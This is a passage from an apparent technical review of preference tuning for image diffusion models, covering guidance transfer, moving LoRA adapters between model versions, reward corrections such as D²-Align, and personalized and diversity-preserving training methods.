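Guidance improved every recipient, but recipients that had already gained more from their own tuning improved less. Much of what cPGD adds therefore seems to overlap with what models learn from other methods, although win rates also have less room to rise when they start high.

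The individual scores suggest that the guidance carries some information about the prompt. The next table gives win rates over plain SDXL on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Added to SDXL | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-NPO | 58.7% | 59.2% | 52.1% | 37.5% |
| PGD | 78.8% | 79.0% | 51.9% | 63.7% |
| cPGD | 80.0% | 80.2% | 50.9% | 64.9% |

Diffusion-NPO raised both preference scores but made images match their prompts less well, as measured by CLIP. PGD and cPGD raised the preference scores much more and also improved the match, while their win rate on the aesthetic score stayed near chance. The SPO-tuned recipient alone beat plain SDXL on CLIP only 33% of the time, and adding cPGD raised this to 54%. Adding a fixed look to every image would not usually make images match their prompts better.

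The comparison is still confounded because the methods also differ in their training and in how strongly they steer the output. A control could give the wrong prompt to the two guiding models and the right one to the recipient. If the gains remained, the guidance would not depend on the prompt. The control would also show how much of the improvement in style, rather than content, depends on the prompt, which CLIP scores cannot show.

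cPGD had a PickScore win rate of 70.2% when its guidance was active in only the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, compared with 79.1% when it was active in all 50. Early steps mostly determine a picture's composition, so cPGD changes more than the fine details.

In a study with 20 participants and 55 prompts, people could choose up to three of six images for each prompt. They chose PGD's image 45.5% of the time, cPGD's 33.0%, Diffusion-DPO's 29.5% and plain SDXL's 18.9%. Jiang and colleagues caution that people may have favoured the most distinctive image over the one that best fit the prompt, which could have exaggerated PGD's lead.

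Jiang and colleagues used the models they had trained from SDXL to guide KOALA, a generator with a different architecture, and KOALA's images improved on PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP. The models' predictions can be added together because KOALA and SDXL use the same compressed representation of images. The SDXL models keep running during sampling and process the prompt themselves, so the sensitivity to prompts could come from them as well as from KOALA.

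### Moving adapters between model versions

A LoRA adapter is harder to move to a new version of a model than an embedding or a prediction, because it consists of changes to particular weight matrices. Those matrices differ in the new version, so a direction that encoded one kind of information may now encode another.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, address this by restricting what an adapter can learn. They write a base weight matrix by its singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, and allow the adapter to change only the largest singular values:

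$$\Delta W = \tilde U\,\Delta\Sigma\,\tilde V^\top$$

Here $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$ contain the leading singular directions and stay frozen, while training adjusts the diagonal matrix $\Delta\Sigma$. Such an adapter can strengthen or weaken features that the base model already has but cannot add new ones. To move it, they project it onto the directions of the target model's weights:

$$\Delta W_t = U_tU_t^\top\,\Delta W_s\,V_tV_t^\top$$

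The subscripts $s$ and $t$ stand for the source and target models. This can work only where the two matrices have similar directions, which Farhadzadeh and colleagues measure as

$$\frac{\lVert U_s^\top U_t\rVert_F^2}{n}$$

with $n$ columns in each matrix. The measure is 1 if the columns span the same space and 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular. They use it to pair up layers and to estimate an overall cost of transfer between 0 and 1. The cost was below 0.5 among relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and among relatives of SDXL, but higher between the two families.

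One test moved an adapter for a fiery blue style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a smaller version with some attention layers removed. The moved adapter's HPSv2 score was 0.307, compared with 0.296 for one trained directly on the smaller model. Copying the changes in singular values without aligning the directions gave a score of only 0.124. Projecting an ordinary rank-32 adapter in the same way also worked poorly, scoring 0.247 compared with 0.315 for direct training.

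Most existing adapters are of this ordinary kind. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProLoRA, which transfers them without special training. ProLoRA splits an adapter into a part in the directions the source weights use and a part in their null space, the directions those weights ignore. It then projects each part onto the corresponding space of the target model, using only pairs of layers with a similarity of at least 0.8.

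An origami-style adapter was moved from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from SDXL. The table gives the HPSv2 score and the style distance from images made with an adapter trained directly on SSD-1B. A lower distance is better.

| Adapter on SSD-1B | Style distance | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly | – | 0.244 |
| ProLoRA | 0.025 | 0.256 |
| ProLoRA without the null-space part | 0.134 | 0.270 |
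| Copied between similar layers | 0.166 | 0.269 |
| Copied without checking similarity | 0.197 | 0.264 |
| No adapter | 0.239 | 0.271 |

ProLoRA reproduced most of the origami style, while plain copying lost most of it. The HPSv2 score does not reflect this loss. It was highest with no adapter, because SSD-1B's ordinary images score better than origami ones. A good preference score after a transplant therefore does not show that the adapter's effect transferred, and anyone who transplants a preference adapter would need to check that the images changed in the same way as in the donor model.

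### Why similar weights are not enough

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, show how badly a transplant can fail even when the weights seem compatible. They moved adapters for animation styles and for subject and camera movements from Wan2.2, a video generator that takes 40 denoising steps, to a distilled version that takes four. For each adapter, they measured how much of its effect survived:

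$$\frac{\text{target with adapter} - \text{target without}}{\text{source with adapter} - \text{source without}}$$

The terms are average scores for the style or movement the adapter was meant to produce. A value of 1 means the adapter had its full effect, 0 means it had none, and a negative value means it moved the score the wrong way.

The two models' weights were almost perfectly aligned by the usual measures. The similarity between their singular directions was above 0.999, and the measured mismatch was about 0.27% for each of the six adapters. But when Li and colleagues attached the adapters directly, the share of the effect that survived in the videos varied widely, from −1.27 to 0.34, with an average of −0.46.

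Realigning the adapters did not solve the problem; with alignment alone, the average was −0.53. Li and colleagues prove that alignment preserves an adapter's rank and singular values if it covers all the directions the adapter uses, but they warn that this does not establish that the visual effect is preserved. The singular values give the strength of an adapter's response along each direction, but the effect of that response depends on the recipient model. If a direction carries information about faces in one model and about lettering in another, an adapter that softened faces in the first will soften lettering in the second, even though its singular values are the same.

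DART therefore also measures what the aligned adapter does in the target. It breaks the adapter into rank-one parts, tests how each part changes the target's predictions at the target's own denoising steps, and adjusts the parts' strengths to fit the response in the source model. This raised the average to 0.13. Three adapters recovered between 28% and 54% of their effect. For the other three, the method reduced nearly all the strengths to about zero, which prevented damage but did not restore the effect.

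LoRA-X, ProLoRA and DART were developed for styles, subjects, movements and faster sampling, and their papers do not test adapters tuned on human preferences. Meral and colleagues propose that preference adapters mostly strengthen abilities the base model already has. If so, these adapters may be easier to move between related models, which should share those abilities.

### What a successful transplant shows

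When a transfer works, the learned change does not depend on the exact weights or prompts used in training. The results for ReNeg and Diffusion-NPO make it unlikely that their gains came from a quirk of one checkpoint. But in these experiments, the new model always shared some of the original model's design. ReNeg requires the same text encoder, guidance requires the same compressed image space, and LoRA-X and ProLoRA require similar weight matrices.

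A successful transplant also does not show that the change is a global style shift. ProLoRA moved adapters that teach a model to draw a particular dog or backpack, and one that lets it generate images in four steps. Neither kind applies a single style to every prompt. A transplant can succeed for any change that related models implement in similar ways, including a prompt-conditional preference.

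A transplanted adapter or embedding can produce varied results in the recipient model without being sensitive to the prompt. ReNeg's embedding is the same for every prompt, but its effect depends on the noisy image and on how the recipient responds to it. The recipient may supply the part of the effect that depends on the prompt, as with the constant vectors that Meral and colleagues used.

Researchers could separate the two contributions by moving two adapters with known differences to the same new checkpoint. They could train one adapter on a reward for saturated colour on every prompt, and the other on the artificial reward suggested earlier, which penalises saturation only when the prompt asks for muted colour. They would then measure each adapter's log-odds shift toward saturation on the new checkpoint, both for prompts that ask for muted colour and for prompts that don't. If the first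 adapter raised saturation for both kinds of prompt and the second lowered it for the muted prompts, the second adapter's dependence on the prompt would have transferred. If both adapters produced the same pattern on the new checkpoint despite behaving differently on the original one, the dependence would have come from the new checkpoint.

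## Training that makes the preference depend on the prompt or the person

Researchers can test whether the global style shift comes from the reward or from the way generators learn by changing the training signal, which stays the same when they move an adapter to a new setting. If a generator learns different preferences for different prompts once the signal contains them, the ordinary signal is the more likely cause of the uniform look. The same reasoning applies to the artificial reward suggested earlier.

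Images may be more varied after such a change because the new signal made the preference depend on the prompt, or because it weakened the global shift or replaced it with a shift toward another look.

### Correcting the reward with one vector

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the DivGenBench benchmark, also propose a remedy, D²-Align. They noticed that the reward model HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, overworked picture for a prompt that asked for minimalism, though a person would score it low. Adding the word "realistic" to a glossy picture's prompt lowered the picture's score, so they looked for a direction in the reward model's text space that would correct the score more generally.

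Like PickScore, HPSv2.1 compares a prompt vector $e$ with an image vector $v$, and its score is their cosine similarity. D²-Align adds a learned vector $b$ to $e$ and subtracts it from $e$, rescales both results to length one, and extrapolates from the second toward the first:

$$e_{\pm} = \frac{e \pm b}{\lVert e \pm b\rVert}, \qquad \tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

With $\omega = 1.5$, the corrected reward is the cosine similarity of $v$ and $\tilde e$.

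Training has two stages. The first trains only $b$, for 3,000 steps. The frozen generator makes images for the training prompts, and the method adds known noise to each image, removes it with the generator's help, and scores the result. The second stage freezes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps.

The correction uses the same $b$ for every prompt. If $v$ and $e$ have length one and $b$ is perpendicular to $e$, both rescalings divide by the same length, and the corrected reward is proportional to

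$$v^\top e + 2\,v^\top b$$

The first term is the original score, and the second does not contain the prompt. In terms of the earlier split, D²-Align changes $g$, the shared part of the reward, and leaves $h$, the prompt-dependent part, as it was. (If $b$ is not exactly perpendicular to $e$, the factor of 2 varies somewhat between prompts, but the direction of the correction does not.)

A global correction can still reveal a conditional preference already present in the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives two points for gloss on every prompt and one point for roughness when the prompt asks for a sketch. A glossy sketch beats a rough one by a point. If the correction takes 1.5 points off gloss everywhere, the rough sketch wins by half a point, while a glossy image still wins by half a point when the prompt just asks for a dog. If the reward model had given nothing for roughness, no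 global correction could have made the rough sketch win while the glossy dog still won.

For one run in the next table, Chen and colleagues replaced DanceGRPO's reward but kept its training procedure and settings. All the tuned generators start from Flux Dev and use HPSv2.1.

| Measure | Flux Dev | DanceGRPO | DanceGRPO, corrected reward | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.319 | 0.343 |
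| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.205 | 0.253 |
| Similarity between faces | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.604 | 0.636 |
| Spread of tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.437 | 0.412 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.641 | 0.636 |

D²-Align covered more styles than the base model, while ordinary DanceGRPO covered fewer. But D²-Align also backpropagates through the reward model and tunes the generator for 20 steps, compared with DanceGRPO's 300, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The run that changed only the reward is a better test, and it raised style coverage from 0.130 to 0.205 and restored most of the lost GenEval score. Much of the narrowing under DanceGRPO therefore comes from the reward rather than from a limit on what the generator can learn.

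The corrected reward also raised the HPSv2.1 score much less, by 0.009 over the base model compared with 0.051 for ordinary DanceGRPO, so some of the variety may have survived because the generator shifted less toward HPSv2.1's preferences. A weaker shift can't fully explain the variety of D²-Align, which raised the score by 0.033 and still had more variety than Flux Dev on all four measures.

Like the earlier DivGenBench results, these measures do not show whether each picture has the style its prompt requested. The user study provides a little evidence on this. People chose D²-Align's images as the best reflection of the requested styles 37.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for Flux Dev. For the requested tones, the figures were 33.7% for D²-Align and 26.7% for Flux Dev.

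It is also unclear why the first stage finds a useful correction. Its loss contains no human judgements, and the stage adjusts the vector $b$ to raise the corrected score of images from the untuned generator. This should turn $b$ toward features that those images share. The second stage then rewards those features, so D²-Align may work partly by keeping the generator close to its original look, much as a penalty for moving away from the base model would. Chen and colleagues instead interpret $b$ as a correction for the reward model's bias. Learning $b$ from real photographs and paintings rather than Flux Dev's own images would help distinguish between these explanations.

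SRPO, the method that increased style coverage in the earlier comparison, adjusts the reward by adding descriptive terms to the reward model's prompt. If the terms are the same for every prompt, they should move the text vectors in similar directions, so this correction is probably mostly global too. In tests by Chen and colleagues, SRPO raised Flux Dev's score on a newer aesthetics predictor from 6.42 to 6.61 but lowered its ImageReward score from 1.67 to 1.53. Together with the drop in HPSv2.1, these results suggest that SRPO moved the images toward a different look, but they are not evidence that the generator learned which look suits which prompt.

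### Adding a reward for matching the prompt

Adding a second reward that depends strongly on the prompt is a more direct way to make the signal conditional. Chen and colleagues repeated their runs with CLIP's prompt-match score alongside HPSv2.1. For comparison, Flux Dev has a style coverage of 0.179 and a GenEval score of 0.663.

| Method | Style coverage, HPSv2.1 only | Style coverage, with CLIP | GenEval, HPSv2.1 only | GenEval, with CLIP |
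|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.522 | 0.581 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.623 | 0.659 |
| D²-Align | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.636 | 0.660 |

Flow-GRPO benefited most. Its style coverage tripled but stayed below the base model's, and it regained about four fifths of the GenEval score it had lost. The faces it generated became more varied, and its range of tones almost doubled, from 0.168 to 0.316.

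GenEval rose for all four methods, but style coverage rose only for Flow-GRPO. A reward for matching the prompt thus seems to help a generator draw the right objects more reliably than it helps it follow the requested style. With DanceGRPO, the CLIP score fell slightly, from 0.293 to 0.286, even though it had been added to the reward, so including prompt-dependent information in the reward does not guarantee that the generator will learn it.

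Flow-GRPO's improvement also has two possible causes. CLIP adds to $h$, but it also reduces HPSv2.1's share of the reward, which weakens the pull toward the look that HPSv2.1 scores highest. Flow-GRPO's HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.367 to 0.343 when CLIP was added to the reward. A useful control would train on HPSv2.1 alone and stop when the score reached 0.343. If style coverage at that point were also about 0.133, the benefit would come from the weaker shift, and the dependence on the prompt would have added nothing.

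The opposite-style tests suggest that adding CLIP to the reward is not enough to make the preference depend on the prompt. DanceFlux was trained with both HPSv2.1 and CLIP in its reward, but its images still moved far toward the preferred look for prompts that specified flaws.

### One generator for many people

Preferences also differ between people, and a generator can take the user as an input. For a user $u$, the reward splits in the same way as before:

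$$r_u(x,c) = g_u(x) + h_u(x,c)$$

Here $g_u$ is what the user likes whatever the prompt, and $h_u$ is how that taste changes with the prompt. Someone who likes muted colours in everything has a strong $g_u$, while someone who likes muted portraits and vivid landscapes has a strong $h_u$. A generator that learned only $g_u$ would give each user their own global style shift and apply it to all their pictures.

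Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, used a method called PPD to build an image generator that adapts to individual users. PPD gives a vision-language model four of a user's past choices, each with the prompt, the preferred image and the rejected one, and uses a hidden state from that model as the user embedding. The embeddings distinguish users. A classifier given an embedding from one of 300 users placed the right user among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance.

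The embedding enters the generator, Stable Cascade, through new cross-attention layers next to those for the text:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V'$$

The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt, and $K'$ and $V'$ come from the user. Training updates only the new layers, using the Diffusion-DPO loss with the user embedding as an extra input. One generator can then serve any user who supplies four choices, including users who were not in the training data.

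Dang and colleagues first tested PPD on three artificial users, whose choices came from CLIP, the LAION aesthetics predictor and HPSv2. The table gives average scores on Parti-Prompts. For each score, PPD used the label of the matching user. The last row comes from three separate generators, each tuned for one user.

| Generator | CLIP | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
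| Diffusion-DPO, no user input | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| PPD | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| Separate generator per user | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

PPD achieved 54% to 77% of the gains of the separate generators. Mixing two or three user labels also gave images with intermediate scores, although training had used only one label at a time. The experiment shows that one set of weights can hold several preferences and apply the one specified in the input. But PPD was given the preference as a label, which is easier than inferring from a prompt that a picture should be rough or faded.

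For real users, Dang and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic and had GPT-4o judge which of two images a user would prefer, based on that user's earlier choices. On pairs with known answers, it agreed with the user 83% of the time. PPD beat plain Stable Cascade in 83% of comparisons for users from the training data and 78% for new users. (The abstract gives 76% for new users.)

These win rates don't measure how much of the improvement comes from personalization. Stable Cascade had no preference tuning on these data, so a generator that had learned only what most users like would probably beat it too. Giving PPD one user's prompt and another user's embedding would measure this. If the win rate stayed near 78%, the embedding would be adding little.

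The tests also do not distinguish a fixed personal style from a preference that adapts to the prompt. Dang and colleagues use the same kind of embedding for every new prompt, and leave choosing the four examples to suit the prompt to future work. The added layer could make prompt-dependent changes difficult. If the user embedding is a single vector, the attention has only one key, so the softmax gives it a weight of 1 and the layer adds the same $V'$ at every image location for every prompt. This would resemble the constant vectors of Meral and colleagues, with one set per user. Later layers could still turn $V'$ into different changes in different images, and an embedding made of several vectors would allow the attention weights to vary.

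Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this with a newer method, *Premier*. They learned an embedding for each user of Flux Dev and combined it with the prompt in an adapter, which outputs a separate adjustment for each word or part of a word. They then gave the adapter an empty prompt in place of the real one. They measured fit to the user's taste with ViPer, a model that scores an image after receiving examples of what the user likes and dislikes.

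| Generator | ViPer score | Match to prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.395 | 0.309 |
| *Premier* | 0.689 | 0.318 |
| *Premier*, empty prompt in adapter | 0.649 | 0.307 |
| *Premier*, without the loss that separates users | 0.450 | 0.316 |

With an empty prompt in the adapter, *Premier* kept 86% of its gain in the ViPer score. Most of what it had learned about a user's taste therefore needed no information about the prompt, at least in the adapter. (The rest of the generator could still make the effect vary between pictures.)

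The data and the training both favour a large prompt-free effect. Most users in the dataset, taken from *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), are simulated. Each has a list of about 50 liked and disliked visual attributes, and the images are generated from prompts with a random selection of those attributes added. A taste built this way consists almost entirely of $g_u$. Wang and colleagues also train the adapter to produce different adjustments for different users when the prompt is empty, so the training itself creates part of the effect.

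The last row of the table suggests that a conditional signal is not always enough. Without the extra loss that pushes users' adjustments apart, the adapter mostly learned what users had in common, even though the training data still linked each user to their own preferred images. The pictures for different users became similar, and only 19% of the gain in the ViPer score remained. The argument from shared gradients would predict this result, while Wang and colleagues attribute it to the adapter overfitting to the text.

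The results for *PrefGen*'s personalised generator also point to a fixed style. Its user embedding has three parts, one of which is a CLIP vector of a single picture the user liked. When Mo and colleagues replaced that part with another user's, a measure of stylistic similarity fell from 59.2 to 53.3. Replacing either of the other two lowered it by less than one point. The generator seems to take most of its style from one liked picture. This does not show that it has learned how the person's taste changes with the subject, though a person might still want a style taken from one picture.

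### Keeping variety and limiting the reward

Other methods try to prevent narrowing without making the signal depend on the prompt's requested style. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, introduce DRIFT, which changes group-based reinforcement learning in three ways. It generates twice as many images per prompt as it needs and keeps a group that lie close together, which removes outliers. It adds noise to the prompt's vectors during training, mostly in the early denoising steps. And it gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group, so that the advantage becomes

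$$\tilde A = A + \lambda A_{\text{int}}$$

where $A_{\text{int}}$ comes from the bonus and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The Vendi score roughly counts the distinct images in a set. With PickScore as the reward on SD3.5M, ordinary tuning cut this score from 72.7 to 36.2. DRIFT reached 44.0, recovering about a fifth of the loss. It also obtained a higher reward than ordinary tuning, so the extra variety did not come from training less effectively.

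Variety among images for one prompt is mostly separate from prompt-conditional preference, since a generator with a global style shift may vary the pose and background while keeping every image glossy. The bonus can also work against the prompt. In a group of mostly rough sketches, a glossy image differs most from the rest and would earn the largest bonus, unless the filter had already removed it. DRIFT therefore reduces the collapse but gives the generator no signal about which look a prompt requires.

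Liu and colleagues argue that the bonus leaves the best possible generator unchanged. This is doubtful, because the bonus adds up to a reward for the variety of the finished images, and a reward on the finished images normally changes which generator is best. But if they are right, a reward model's preference for gloss would also remain in the best possible generator.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, make a different part of the signal depend on the prompt. They point out that prompts differ in how high their images can score, while common methods use one target for all of them:

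$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

They argue that pushing every prompt toward the same $C$ encourages a generator to exploit flaws in the reward. The constant itself has no effect on the gradient, but this loss keeps rewarding higher scores even after a prompt's images have reached their realistic limit. A loss based on the distance to a ceiling shrinks as the score approaches that ceiling.

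PG-OT generates 50 images for each prompt before training and scores them with several reward models. It keeps the images that no other image matches or beats on every score. Training then moves the scores of new images toward those of this set, keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. GPT-4o checks for signs of collapse and drops unreliable reward models. A second phase then raises the score ceilings as better images appear.

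People preferred PG-OT's images to those of its base model, SD3.5-Turbo, in 76% of comparisons, and to those of the other tuned versions in 61% to 80%. The prompt-specific ceilings alone explain little of this. With the full method, 17.1% of images improved on all four reward models. With the ceilings but without the rest of PG-OT, 13.7% or 10.8% did, depending on how Ba and colleagues combined the scores. The best ordinary run with several rewards reached 13.4%.

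A ceiling limits how far training pushes a prompt's images, but the reward models still set the direction. If a reward model gives polished sketches higher scores, the ceiling for a sketch prompt comes from the most polished of its 50 images, and training moves the others toward them. The log-odds shift could then differ between prompts even though the reward model favors polish for all of them. PG-OT is therefore another way to weaken a global shift, but its tests do not include prompts for the opposite style.

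### A deliberate taste

Guo and colleagues report that the developers of Flux Krea found consistent biases in popular aesthetic reward models and argued that averaging people's tastes leads to a compromise that satisfies nobody. The developers instead tuned a raw version of Flux toward their own team's taste.

When many people's choices are pooled, opposing tastes cancel out, leaving the qualities most people mildly like, such as clean detail. Choices from a single team can preserve a stronger, less common preference.

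But a deliberate taste still favors one kind of picture, so training on it replaces one global target with another and doesn't make the training signal depend on the prompt. Flux Krea may have done well on requests for flaws partly because its developers dislike the polished AI look, a taste that conflicts less with a rough or badly lit picture than the average taste does. A fair test of Flux Krea would ask for the opposite of its style, a smooth, glossy picture with an obvious AI look, and compare the result with the raw version's.
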